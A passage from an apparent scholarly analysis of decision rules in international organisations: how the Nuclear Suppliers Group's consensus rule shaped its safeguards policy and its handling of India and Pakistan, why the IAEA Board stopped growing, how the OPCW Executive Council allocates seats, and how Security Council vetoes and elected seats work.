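ITER's members required unanimity for the decisions that mattered most to them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), made up of nuclear exporters, makes every decision by consensus and has no founding treaty.

### Why seven exporters met in London

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied and that used heavy water from the United States, as Hibbs recounts in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2024). The IAEA had no right to inspect the reactor, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the agency existed.

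That July, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, and his staff discussed holding a meeting of nuclear suppliers. A committee of members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had already listed some exports that should require IAEA inspection, but France had not joined the treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and would not accept export rules tied to it. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to trace what followed. The State Department kept the group small to improve the chances of agreement, inviting only Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. These six and the United States met in London in 1975 and tried to keep their work secret.

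The suppliers quickly agreed on a list of sensitive exports and on several conditions, such as a buyer's promise not to use the items for nuclear explosions. They disagreed about whether a buyer should have to open all its nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors (full-scope safeguards) or only the sites that used imported items. Under the weaker condition, a country could run an imported reactor under inspection and make bomb material in an uninspected plant it had built itself.

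By September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers wanted full-scope safeguards and that two more would accept them if France did. France refused, and in November the seven settled for guidelines that did not require them.

The group met for the last time that decade in September 1977. Stewart blames France's refusal for leaving the group's work unfinished, but his evidence suggests the United States was also responsible. President Carter's officials cared most about reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and they had started a separate international study of it. French officials said they saw no need for another meeting but would not block one if the others wanted it.

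As early as 1976, Britain had signs that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses that can also drive the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. The group had not agreed any controls on such dual-use goods, so Britain restricted its own exports and then approached other governments one at a time. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Without the break in regular meetings, the group might still not have stopped Pakistan, but Britain would have had a place to raise the alarm.

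The group met again in March 1991, mainly, according to Stewart, because Iraq's secret weapons programme had been discovered. France now said it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards. The group adopted the requirement in Warsaw in April 1992, nearly seventeen years after France first blocked it, and France joined the NPT that August. Six governments, including both superpowers, had failed to persuade France, which changed its policy only after the Cold War ended and its old objection to the NPT had become harder to defend.

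### From seven members to 48

Fifteen governments had joined by the time the guidelines appeared in 1978. The founders looked for states that could supply nuclear goods and were likely to share their aims. They left out Australia because inviting it as a uranium producer would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. They also discussed admitting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but did not reach a decision.

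The group later admitted every member of the European Union as a matter of policy. Hibbs's *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) quotes an official from one exporting country who said a few of these members were "not real nuclear suppliers". China joined in 2004. The group had 45 members in 2008 and has 48 today.

A new member needs the consent of all the existing ones. In 2001 they agreed on five factors to consider, which the group's official description sets out in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). A candidate should

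- be able to supply the listed goods, or have them pass through its territory
- follow the guidelines
- have export controls in its own law
- belong to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and comply with it
- support international efforts against weapons of mass destruction.

The text says members should consider these factors "among others", which leaves open whether a state outside the NPT can join. France was outside the NPT when it became a founding member.

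### How the group works

The group has two sets of guidelines, one for goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and another, added in 1992, for dual-use goods. Neither is legally binding. Each government applies them through its own law and decides whether to license a sale, and the group never votes on individual exports. When a member refuses to sell a dual-use item, it tells the others, and they are supposed to consult it before approving a similar sale.

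The members meet once a year in a plenary, and a consultative group works between plenaries. The NSG has no secretariat or common budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork, the United States runs the system for sharing information, and Germany hosts the website.

Both power indices described earlier give each of the 48 members 1/48 of the power, or 2.1%. States outside the group have none, even though its guidelines set the terms on which they can buy nuclear goods. Members that import these goods must give the same assurances as outsiders, but they can block changes to the guidelines. An outsider can announce that it follows the guidelines, but this gives it no rights in the group. Developing countries have long called the group a cartel.

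The consensus rule also makes the effects of each admission hard to reverse. A new member can block any later applicant, so existing members have to consider which applicants it might block.

### The exemption for India, 2005 to 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would work towards nuclear trade. The Bush administration wanted India as a counterweight to China. American law had blocked nuclear trade with India since the 1974 test. The NSG's rule on full-scope safeguards also blocked it, because India had nuclear weapons and would not let inspectors into its military sites.

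The American government first considered asking the group to adopt criteria that any state in India's position could meet. But France, Russia and the United States all hoped to sell reactors to India, and they pressed for an exception for India alone, without criteria. China argued for "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean equal treatment for Pakistan.

In return, according to the IAEA document, India offered to

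- separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and accept IAEA inspections at the civilian sites
- sign an additional agreement giving inspectors wider access
- support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology
- tighten its export controls and follow the NSG's guidelines
- keep its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of bomb material.

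The IAEA's part of the bargain was in place by August 2008, but NSG members met that month and failed to agree. They tried again in September. Mehr News Agency's *نشست دوباره گروه تامین کنندگان هسته ای برای بررسی قرارداد هند-آمریکا*, an Iranian report that drew on China's Xinhua agency, named Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland as opponents. They were mainly concerned that India would get the benefits of nuclear trade without joining the NPT.

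The United States put diplomatic pressure on the reluctant governments, and the group approved the exemption that month. Members could now sell to India's inspected civilian sites. They had to report sales of specially designed nuclear goods to the group and consult regularly on how the exemption was working, with a meeting if they thought one necessary. Members also agreed that the exemption did not make India a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

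These terms gave the objectors something to show at home, but little control over later sales. They could call for a meeting if India tested another bomb, for example, but any collective response would again need every member's agreement, including that of India's suppliers. The group's meetings are confidential, so it is hard to separate the effect of India's promises from the effect of American pressure.

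### India and Pakistan apply, 2016

Members began discussing Indian membership in 2011, and India formally applied in May 2016. Pakistan followed within days, with China's encouragement. Kimball's *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (2016) reports that on 3 June the American secretary of state, John Kerry, wrote to several doubtful governments asking them to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission". Because the group decides by consensus, he needed them only to refrain from objecting.

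On 7 June China's ambassador in Vienna wrote to the group's chair, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, objecting to any formal discussion of the applications. The ambassador described NPT membership as a prerequisite, which went further than the 2001 wording supports. The members discussed the subject in Vienna on 9 June and at their plenary in Seoul from 20 to 24 June. India's top diplomat flew to Seoul, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi lobbied President Xi Jinping at a summit in Tashkent. The plenary decided only to continue the discussion.

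Accounts differ on who opposed India's admission. India's foreign ministry blamed procedural hurdles on "one country", clearly China. Mehr News Agency's *پذیرش اعضای جدید در گروه تأمینکنندگان هستهای نیازبه مذاکره دارد*, a report based on Reuters and published shortly before the Seoul meeting, listed China, Austria, New Zealand, South Africa and Turkey as opponents. Diplomats told Kimball's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, that "a number of" governments had joined China in asking for more consultation, including some that publicly supported India.

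These accounts may all be partly right, because they count different things. A government could favour India's entry in principle and still want general criteria first. Once China had objected, other members did not need to object, so they could stay on good terms with India and the United States while China took the blame.

The members also feared that whichever of India and Pakistan joined first would keep the other out. Grossi got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan later. One government objected to his proposal on procedural grounds, and others thought it favoured India. Nobody could have forced India to keep the promise once it was a member. A formal rule barring India from objecting would have been firmer, but it would have made an exception to the consensus rule for one of the group's most important decisions.

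India wanted the members to judge it on its own record. Pakistan and China wanted criteria for all states outside the NPT. China then hardened its public position, saying India should first join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, which would mean giving up its arsenal. The same condition would exclude Pakistan, so many members concluded that China was not serious about admitting its ally either. Hibbs reports that China had also linked the issue to American opposition to China's entry into a separate group that controls missile exports, and that it worried NSG membership would help India's case for a permanent seat on the Security Council.

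By late 2024 Jordan and Namibia had applied too, and the group had not decided on any application since 2018. Hibbs found that a significant number of members opposed admitting India or Pakistan at that time. India had joined three other export-control groups, and one NSG official described it as "difficult" in them. Pakistan had little record of administering export controls. Neither India nor China was pressing for a decision.

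Little had changed by 2026. Argentina, which chaired the group, reported to the NPT's review conference in May on the plenaries of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The report, Tropepi's *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), covers changes to the control lists, a review of enrichment rules and work with African states, but does not mention the membership applications. In June Slovakia restated its "constructive approach" to Indian membership during a visit by Modi, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

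### How equal the members are

The consensus rule gives Austria the same formal power as China, but China has held out much longer. The six governments named as opponents in 2008 gave way within weeks of the failed August meeting, while China has kept India out since 2016. Austria and New Zealand appear on the reported lists of opponents in both 2008 and 2016, and Hibbs thinks American pressure may have worn down nearly every objector except China by the end of 2016.

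The difference probably lies in what each state would lose by holding out alone. A small state with close ties to Washington can lose a lot in a quarrel over a subject in which it has no commercial interest. China was already a rival of both the United States and India, and it had its own reasons to keep India out. The group also needed China to control the world's reactor trade, as it had needed France in 1975, but it could do its work without Austria or New Zealand, which have no nuclear power stations.

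The comparison has limits because the two decisions differed. The 2008 exemption came with conditions that may have satisfied some objectors, while membership would have given India a permanent say in the group's decisions. China did not block the exemption, despite its complaint about discrimination. But small states with doubts could let China object for them in 2016, while in 2008 they had no large state to do so.

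### Selling outside the agreement

When the group cannot agree, a large exporter can sell anyway and claim that an exception applies, an option that a small state lacks. The 1992 rule let members honour existing contracts and supply items essential to the safety of existing plants. Hibbs describes how Russia and China used these exceptions.

| Sale | Exception claimed | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
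| Russian reactors for India | A trade agreement of 1988 | The United States asked for proof of a contract, and Russia gave none | The sale went ahead |
| Russian fuel for India's Tarapur plant, 2001 | Safety | Nearly all members thought it broke the guidelines | Russia suspended supplies in 2004 |
| More Russian fuel for Tarapur, 2006 | Safety | Little opposition | Russia delivered the fuel |
| Two Chinese reactors for Pakistan, announced in 2010 | An earlier trade agreement | The United States objected, and China gave no proof of a contract | The sale went ahead, and China sold more |

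Members responded differently to Russia's fuel sales to India after the United States began seeking its own nuclear trade with India. Those that had treated the first sale as a breach had less reason to object to later sales when Washington wanted the rule relaxed.

China's sales were also tied to the Indian exemption. When it joined in 2004, China told the group that it would keep supplying fuel for two reactors it had already sold to Pakistan, at Chashma. It did not mention plans for more. In 2006 Pakistani officials said that China intended to sell more but would not announce it until the United States and India had completed their agreement. China announced the third and fourth Chashma reactors in 2010 and later built others near Karachi.

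The other members had few ways to respond. The group cannot limit a member's exports, and a formal finding that China had broken the guidelines would have needed China's agreement. By 2017 members were no longer actively pursuing the matter at their meetings. China could therefore block India's entry and still supply Pakistan. Austria, which had no reactors to sell, could not do the same.

### Whether consent leads to compliance

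The main defence of consensus is that governments are more likely to carry out rules they have accepted. This matters in the NSG because each member has to put the guidelines into its own law. The group's technical work gives the argument some support. A review of the control lists between 2010 and 2013 produced 54 agreed amendments, and members have kept updating the lists while the applications have stalled. In 2025 they adjusted the temperature range for controlled turboexpanders, a type of industrial turbine, according to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026).

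Cold War cooperation is better evidence, because the members were enemies. The Soviet Union and the United States both pursued a West German exporter who was sending Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan under false declarations. Soviet authorities also cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were shipping heavy water in amounts just below the 1,000 kilograms that would have triggered controls. But both governments already wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so they might have acted the same way under any voting rule.

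Russia had accepted the 1992 rule and China accepted it on joining, but both later justified valuable sales with claims that most other members rejected. This fits Maggi and Morelli's model, in which high stakes tempt members to break even rules they agreed to. Majority voting would not have prevented the Chashma sale. If 32 of the 48 members, two thirds, had voted against it, they would still have had no means of stopping it, and China might have left the group.

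The clearer drawback of consensus is delay. France's refusal held up full-scope safeguards for nearly seventeen years, and the group has left India's and Pakistan's applications undecided for ten. Supporters and critics of India's entry disagree about whether the second delay has done harm. Supporters say export controls need to include every state with advanced nuclear technology. Critics such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand think admitting a state outside the NPT would weaken the treaty, so they see the delay as a success.

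Consensus also protects what the group has already agreed, including its exceptions. Hibbs expects it to stop any one member from rewriting the guidelines in its own favour, at least in the short term. India's exemption is secure because any one of its suppliers could block an attempt to revoke it. The exemption lets India buy reactors and fuel without being a member, so joining would mainly give it prestige and a say in the rules.

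## Why the IAEA Board stopped growing, 1977 to 2026

No single state can veto an amendment to the IAEA Statute, whereas one objector can keep a new member out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The IAEA's members enlarged the Board twice in the agency's first sixteen years but have added only one seat in the 53 years since. When the Board grew to 34 seats in 1973, the agency had 103 members. Today it has 182 members and 35 Board seats, so the share of members with a seat has fallen from 33% to 19%.

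### Five seats refused, one seat granted

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Their case was that both areas had too few seats for their share of the membership, and Mayhew sets out the figures from the agency's records. Africa had 25 of the 109 members (23%) but 15% of the seats, while the Middle East and South Asia had 16 members (15%) but 10% of the seats. States in these two areas waited more than nine years on average for a turn on the Board, compared with less than six for states elsewhere. The five sponsors also wanted to end the ban on immediate re-election.

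Britain doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently. The United States argued that technology and financial support should count alongside geography, and Bangladesh replied that the Americans had discovered "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". Niger thought it absurd that the areas with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard. The Board's chairman also reported a worry that every other area would follow with its own request.

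In 1978 the sponsors cut their request to one extra seat for each area, but there was still no consensus. The General Conference asked the Board to consider the matter further, and repeated the request in the following years. In 1980 the chairman found that one group favored two extra seats, a larger group favored five, a third wanted to rethink the whole article, and a fourth was undecided. Senegal had pointed out that members adopted the 1970 amendment by a vote, but nobody put the 1977 proposal to a vote. The two areas, Africa and the Middle East and South Asia, had only 41 members between them, and a two-thirds majority of all 109 members would have required 73.

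China joined the agency in 1984. That June the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend an extra designated seat for China, and the General Conference approved the amendment the same year. China has sat on the Board since 1984, although the amendment came into force only in 1990.

The sitting members' self-interest partly explains the difference. China had nuclear weapons and a large nuclear programme, which gave it a strong claim to one of the nine seats for the world's most advanced states, so it could have displaced a sitting member. Adding a tenth seat protected the nine designated members, but adding elected seats offered them no benefit.

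The voting arithmetic also favoured China. On the 34-member Board, the Western states and Japan had exactly the twelve votes needed to block decisions that require a two-thirds majority, such as the budget. Eight of these votes belonged to designated members (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United States and West Germany) and the other four to the elected members from Western Europe. The table assumes that every member votes.

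| Board | Votes for two thirds | Votes needed to block | Votes of Western states and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 seats, as in 1977 | 23 | 12 | 12 |
| 35, with China | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 36, with one more seat for each of the two areas | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| 39, as the five sponsors proposed | 26 | 14 | 12 |

China's seat left this blocking minority intact, while even the reduced request of 1978 would have ended it. In 1985 Belgium defended a plan for a Board of 44 because it preserved the "blocking third", and said that no proposal without one had any chance. Under that plan a decision would have needed 30 votes, and the Western states and Japan could expect to hold 15, again just enough to block. Belgium said this eight years after the first request, so it doesn't prove that other governments had refused the five seats to keep their blocking minority.

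Pakistan told the Board in 1984 that years of refusing a small increase had made a much bigger one necessary. Canada questioned whether members should reopen the subject of elected seats so soon after adding a designated one.

### The search for a formula

Spain tried in 1982 to replace this bargaining with a formula. Its formula would have set the number of seats by dividing the agency's membership by a factor that was the same for every area, so the Board would have grown as states joined and soon reached about 43 seats. The designated seats would have gone to the states with the greatest agency-verified nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, so a challenger could have claimed one by citing its capacity figure.

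But generating capacity measures only one kind of advancement. Australia, which held its area's designated seat, mined uranium but had no nuclear power stations. Spain's plan merged Australia's area with the Far East, where Australia would have ranked behind Japan and South Korea. Developing countries largely ignored the plan and kept asking for the five elected seats. Zambia complained that a simple imbalance had turned into "the thorny problem of amending Article VI as a whole".

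Spain's later proposal set the Board at 44 members, with 20 designated seats. Italy and others also proposed 44 members, but with 17 designated seats, and Argentina proposed 38 members. The Soviet Union saw no need for radical change. The United States warned that a Board of 44 would find it harder to reach consensus and might start to behave like a legislature rather than an executive body.

In 1988 a working group under a Brazilian chairman tested six ways of dividing the seats among the areas: by number of member states, population, nuclear power, research capability, output of uranium and other source material, and payments to the agency. Counting member states favours Africa, population favours the areas that contain China and India, nuclear power and payments favour North America, Western Europe and Japan, and uranium output favours Canada, Australia and Niger. The group concluded that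 its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor". The only practical result was that the Board opened two of its committees to non-members, which it could do without amending the Statute.

Members next tried combining several factors. According to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), 48 states met in May 1995. Seven supported a Board of 45, four wanted six more designated seats, and five wanted three more, two of them for South Korea and Ukraine under a gentlemen's agreement. Sixteen opposed any enlargement and sixteen expressed no view. The Philippines submitted thirteen criteria for judging which states were most advanced, deliberately leaving out the ability to build nuclear weapons. Members could not agree on these criteria either, so the Board kept designating members in alphabetical order, which presumably avoided the need to rank them.

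A group of experts took over that June. The list it produced, printed in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), has seven headings:

- nuclear reactors
- production of uranium and nuclear fuel
- radiation protection and safety
- research and development
- uses in medicine, farming and industry
- help given to other countries and to the agency
- safeguards and non-proliferation.

The experts marked which indicators they could count, such as the number of power reactors, and which needed a yes or no, such as whether a state had an independent regulator. They put question marks beside financial contributions and the whole heading on non-proliferation, because members disagreed about whether these should count. One indicator under that heading was membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, which held a designated seat, had not joined it.

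The list had a fair amount of support, but the experts could not agree on how much weight each item should carry. Suppose state X scores 9 out of 10 for its reactors and 3 for its fuel industry, while state Y scores 5 and 8. If reactors count for 70% of the total and the fuel industry for 30%, X wins by 7.2 to 5.9. If those weights are swapped, Y wins by 7.1 to 4.8. A government that knows its own scores can work out which weights would give it a seat, so governments debating the weights are also debating who sits on the Board. The Board's chairman in 1997 doubted that agreement on weights was necessary "or perhaps even possible", and proposed using the list only as a guide. According to Mayhew, members have not attempted anything similar since.

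### The amendment of 1999

The chairman combined the list of criteria with a Board of 41 members and a list assigning every member state to an area. The three measures could only take effect together. He wanted every state assigned to an area because a state outside all eight could never sit on the Board, which contradicted the Statute's principle that members are equal. His draft assigned states by geography, which placed Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area with Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria. The African Group and Morocco had their own plans to enlarge the Board, and the General Conference endorsed none of them.

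Japan offered a new text in 1998. Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, called it a good basis for negotiation but asked that each area have the right to decide who joined it. In a second letter, Kuwait said the Arab states could accept any solution that did not place Israel in their area before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East".

Japan's text would have required a two-thirds vote of the General Conference to confirm the list. In June 1999 Slovenia proposed raising this to 90% and requiring consensus within the affected areas for any later change to the list. On 1 October the General Conference adopted the amendment, which would expand the Board from 35 members to 43, with designated seats rising from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25.

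To take effect, the amendment needs the usual acceptance by two thirds of the agency's members and a list that places every member in an area. The Board and the General Conference must each approve this list by 90% of those voting. On a Board of 35, four votes against the list can defeat it. If all 125 states on the chairman's 1997 draft had voted in the General Conference, thirteen could have blocked the list. Fifteen of the 125 were Arab states. Slovenia's change got the amendment adopted by giving the Arab members a way to stop it from taking effect.

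The condition also prevents members from leaving Israel out, since the list has to cover every state. A group of governments working on the problem has suggested placing Israel in Western Europe, without success. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some said there were several and others said the subject was too sensitive for one to exist.

### Why the target recedes

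Acceptance by two thirds of the members is slow even when nobody objects, as the six-year wait over China's seat shows. The number of acceptances needed also rises by two for every three new members. The amendment needed 96 acceptances in 2007, and the dates in the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) show that 47 states had accepted it by August of that year. By 2025 it needed 120 and had 68, according to the same document. The number still missing had risen from 49 to 52, even though 21 more states had accepted.

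A government has little reason to hurry, because acceptance takes up its parliament's time and brings no benefit until about fifty other states accept and the members agree on a list.

Of the 68 states that have accepted the 1999 amendment, 41 are European and only eight are African. This complicates Mayhew's conclusion that, with some exceptions, developing countries pressed for enlargement while developed ones resisted or delayed it, although that conclusion describes the debates well. Of the five sponsors of 1977, Libya and Pakistan have accepted the amendment, but Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted it either, although American delegates have defended it as the proper way to change the Board. Iran wants to go further than the amendment and redesign the Board. Since 2015 it has complained of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent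 membership" of technologically advanced states.

### Kazakhstan and the states without an area

The Statute names the eight areas but does not list the states in each. Each area group decides which states to admit and has no duty to admit any. By 2023 seventeen members belonged to no group, so they could not stand for the elected seats. One was Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, which had been trying to join a group for thirty years. The chairman's 1997 draft had put Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia, and a later informal proposal put it in Eastern Europe.

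In September 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the area groups to be flexible, but it could not order them to admit any state. Another informal proposal would have required a group that left an application unanswered to give up one of its elected seats, once, to a state without an area. It also failed to win support.

Kazakhstan then put pressure on the Far East group. Area groups normally settle in private whose turn it is to take an elected seat, and the General Conference confirms their choice. Just before the September 2025 conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would stand for the Far East's seat against the Philippines, the group's expected candidate. A contest would have let the whole membership decide who took the seat, and some members feared it would disrupt the conference.

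Delegates negotiated a deal on the floor of the hall. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would enter the Far East group if no member objected before the Board met in November, a silence procedure that was in effect a consensus rule. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate decision, possibly so that anyone who wanted to keep it out would have to do so openly. The Philippines won the seat (IAEA, 2025), and Kazakhstan had joined the group by late November, according to Kazakhstan Today (2025).

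Twelve states still have no area. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan advances sovereign equality agenda at the IAEA* names Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal as the five that have joined one. Kyrgyzstan's absence from that list suggests that it was not admitted. These admissions did not settle which area Israel should join, so they were only a small step towards placing every state in an area.

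The General Conference of September 2026 left the Board at 35 members. Timor-Leste had become the agency's 182nd member, as allAfrica's *Southern Africa* reported, so the number of acceptances needed to enlarge the Board rose to 122. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* lists the eleven states elected to the Board, and Kazakhstan is not among them. The Philippines holds the Far East's own elected seat until 2027. There was little agreement on other subjects either. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, quoted Russia's mission in Vienna as saying that the conference had adopted none of its five traditional resolutions.

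### Chemical weapons: seats judged by published data

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, could draw on the IAEA's example. The convention bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors visit civilian chemical plants. States with the largest chemical industries would face most of the inspections, so they wanted lasting representation. The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), run by an Executive Council of 41 states. Article VIII reserves 16 of the seats for states with large chemical industries.

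| Region | Seats | Reserved for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia, or Latin America and the Caribbean, in turn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

A state qualifies if it has one of the most significant chemical industries in its region, judged by internationally reported and published data. Unlike at the IAEA, states compete for these seats only within their region, so Brazil does not have to show that its industry is more advanced than Germany's. The sitting council, unlike the IAEA's Board, has no part in the choice. Each region puts forward its candidates, and the conference of all member states elects them for two years.

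The rule avoided a dispute over worldwide rankings but did not solve the problem that had defeated the IAEA's experts. The convention does not specify whether to measure an industry by its sales, its output or the number of plants open to inspection. It provides that the largest industries should hold these seats "as a rule", and requires each region to consider other regional factors too. Governments could therefore sign without agreeing on weights, leaving each region to settle them later or take turns. Agreeing within a region is easier than agreeing worldwide because fewer states are involved and neighbours' industries are easier to compare.

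The OPCW's membership has also grown faster than its Council. The convention came into force in 1997 with 87 parties and now has 193, but the Council still has 41 seats. The share of members with a seat has therefore fallen from 47% to 21%, close to the IAEA's 19%. The convention provides for a review of the Council's composition only after states have destroyed their declared weapons and the factories that made them. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

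The OPCW has also avoided the dispute over Israel, but only because Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention without ratifying it and so needs no region there. If Israel ratified, members would have to decide which region to place it in, the question that has held up the IAEA's list since 1999.

Elections make the reserved seats less secure than the IAEA's designated ones. Russia has one of the largest chemical industries in Eastern Europe and had sat on the Council since the Council began. In November 2023, during Russia's war in Ukraine, the member states did not re-elect it. Russia still has its designated seat on the IAEA Board.

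## The Security Council since 1990: vetoes, elected seats and failed reforms

Russia lost its elected seat on the chemical weapons council during its war in Ukraine, but under the UN Charter it has a permanent seat on the Security Council, where it has vetoed resolutions about that war. Governments have discussed changing who sits on the Council and who has a veto for more than thirty years. They have agreed to hold a debate after each veto, but they have not agreed on any changes to the Charter.

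### Vetoes since 1990

Permanent members vetoed ten draft resolutions in the 1990s, the fewest in any decade, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. The United States was by far the strongest state at the time, and few governments were willing or able to oppose it. Vetoes have since become much more frequent.

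| Period | Vetoes cast | Drafts and amendments blocked | Blocked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2014 | 36 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 2015 to 2024 | 47 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

There are more vetoes than blocked drafts because two permanent members can veto the same text. China, Russia and the United States have cast all the vetoes since 1990. Britain and France last used theirs in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft resolution on the US invasion of Panama.

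Syria accounts for more of the increase than any other subject. Between the start of Syria's civil war in 2011 and the end of 2025, Russia vetoed 18 drafts on the country, and China joined it on ten. One of the vetoed drafts would have referred the conflict to the International Criminal Court, and several later ones would have kept open the border crossings used for aid. China has cast most of its vetoes since 2007, each time alongside Russia. It vetoes less than Russia and often abstains when Russia vetoes alone.

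In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. Eleven members voted for it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. *Squaring the Circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) points out that states avoid the Yalta rule on abstaining in their own disputes by calling the matter a "situation" rather than a dispute. In February 2025 Russia vetoed two amendments to an American draft on the war. The Council then adopted the draft with ten votes, while Britain and France abstained.

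The United States has used its veto mostly to protect Israel. In June and September 2025 it vetoed drafts on the war in Gaza that the other 14 members supported, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). Russia and China have also vetoed American drafts on Gaza, most recently in March 2024.

From the Council's founding to the end of 2025, the Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 vetoes and the United States 94. Many of the Soviet vetoes kept new members out of the United Nations in its early years. Excluding votes on membership and on candidates for Secretary-General, the totals are 104 and 87, according to SCProcedure's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*.

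These counts measure obstruction imperfectly. Governments sometimes put a doomed draft to a vote to make an opponent veto it in public, which raises the count, and they drop other drafts because they expect them to fail, which lowers it.

### Drafts that never reach a vote

A permanent member can often get what it wants by warning the others privately that it will vote no. The researcher Céline Nahory called this the "hidden veto". In 2004, as Hosli and colleagues recount, France proposed a resolution on children in armed conflict, based on a UN report that listed the countries concerned. The list included Chechnya and Northern Ireland, so Russia and Britain objected. The drafters replaced "armed conflicts" with "situations of concern", and the Council adopted the text unanimously, so the dispute does not appear in counts of vetoes.

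Elected members may also leave a subject alone because they expect a veto. The veto does not apply to the agenda, but there is little point in adding an item if a veto would block any action on it. Elected members are also at a disadvantage on old disputes such as Cyprus, because they leave after two years while the permanent five remember every earlier round of talks. A delegate from Cameroon complained that the Council was becoming "a body of five plus ten members".

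Nobody can count the drafts that governments never wrote because they expected a veto. Security Council Report says that divisions among the permanent members have hindered the Council's work on Myanmar and Sudan. This is plausible, but the Council sometimes fails to act for other reasons. It did little to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, largely because governments did not want to send troops.

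### The debate rule of 2022

On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a resolution led by Liechtenstein. The Assembly must now meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the subject, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same matter. The state that cast the veto gets priority on the list of speakers but does not have to speak. The first such debate took place that June, after China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea.

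The rule does not seem to have made vetoes rarer. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. The wars in Gaza and Ukraine divided the great powers, so there might have been even more vetoes without the rule. But a government that has already decided to vote against all fourteen other members probably won't change its mind to avoid another debate.

The rule also applies only to vetoes that a state casts. A private threat to veto triggers no debate, so the rule could make threats slightly more attractive. The rule does give states outside the Council a regular occasion to question the permanent members.

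The Assembly has had a stronger procedure since 1950, when it adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. When a veto has blocked the Council, the Assembly can meet in emergency session and recommend action itself. The Council can call such a session by a procedural vote, which no state can veto. It did so two days after Russia's veto in February 2022. On 2 March, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. The demand was not binding, and Russia ignored it. In September 2025 the Assembly committed to keep using the procedure.

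France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to refrain voluntarily from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. France and Britain, which had already stopped using the veto, support pledges of this kind, but China, Russia and the United States have not joined them.

### What an elected seat is worth

By the calculations described earlier, an elected member has 0.19% of the Council's voting power on one index and 1.65% on the other. If its vote were worth so little, other governments would have no reason to pay for it. Several economists have looked for evidence that governments do pay for elected members' votes.

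*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid that developing countries received while on the Council with their aid in other years. American aid rose by 59% when a country joined, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8%. For a typical developing country, that meant about $16 million more a year from the United States and $1 million more from the United Nations. The effect was larger in years when the Council dealt with major crises. The increase in UN aid came mostly from UNICEF, the children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence.

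Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found a similar pattern in lending. Their *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. Elected members got more World Bank projects than their economic and political circumstances would predict, but the size of their loans did not change. Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009), which covers 1951 to 2004, found that elected members were more likely to be in an IMF lending programme and that their loans had fewer conditions. The United States is the largest shareholder in both institutions.

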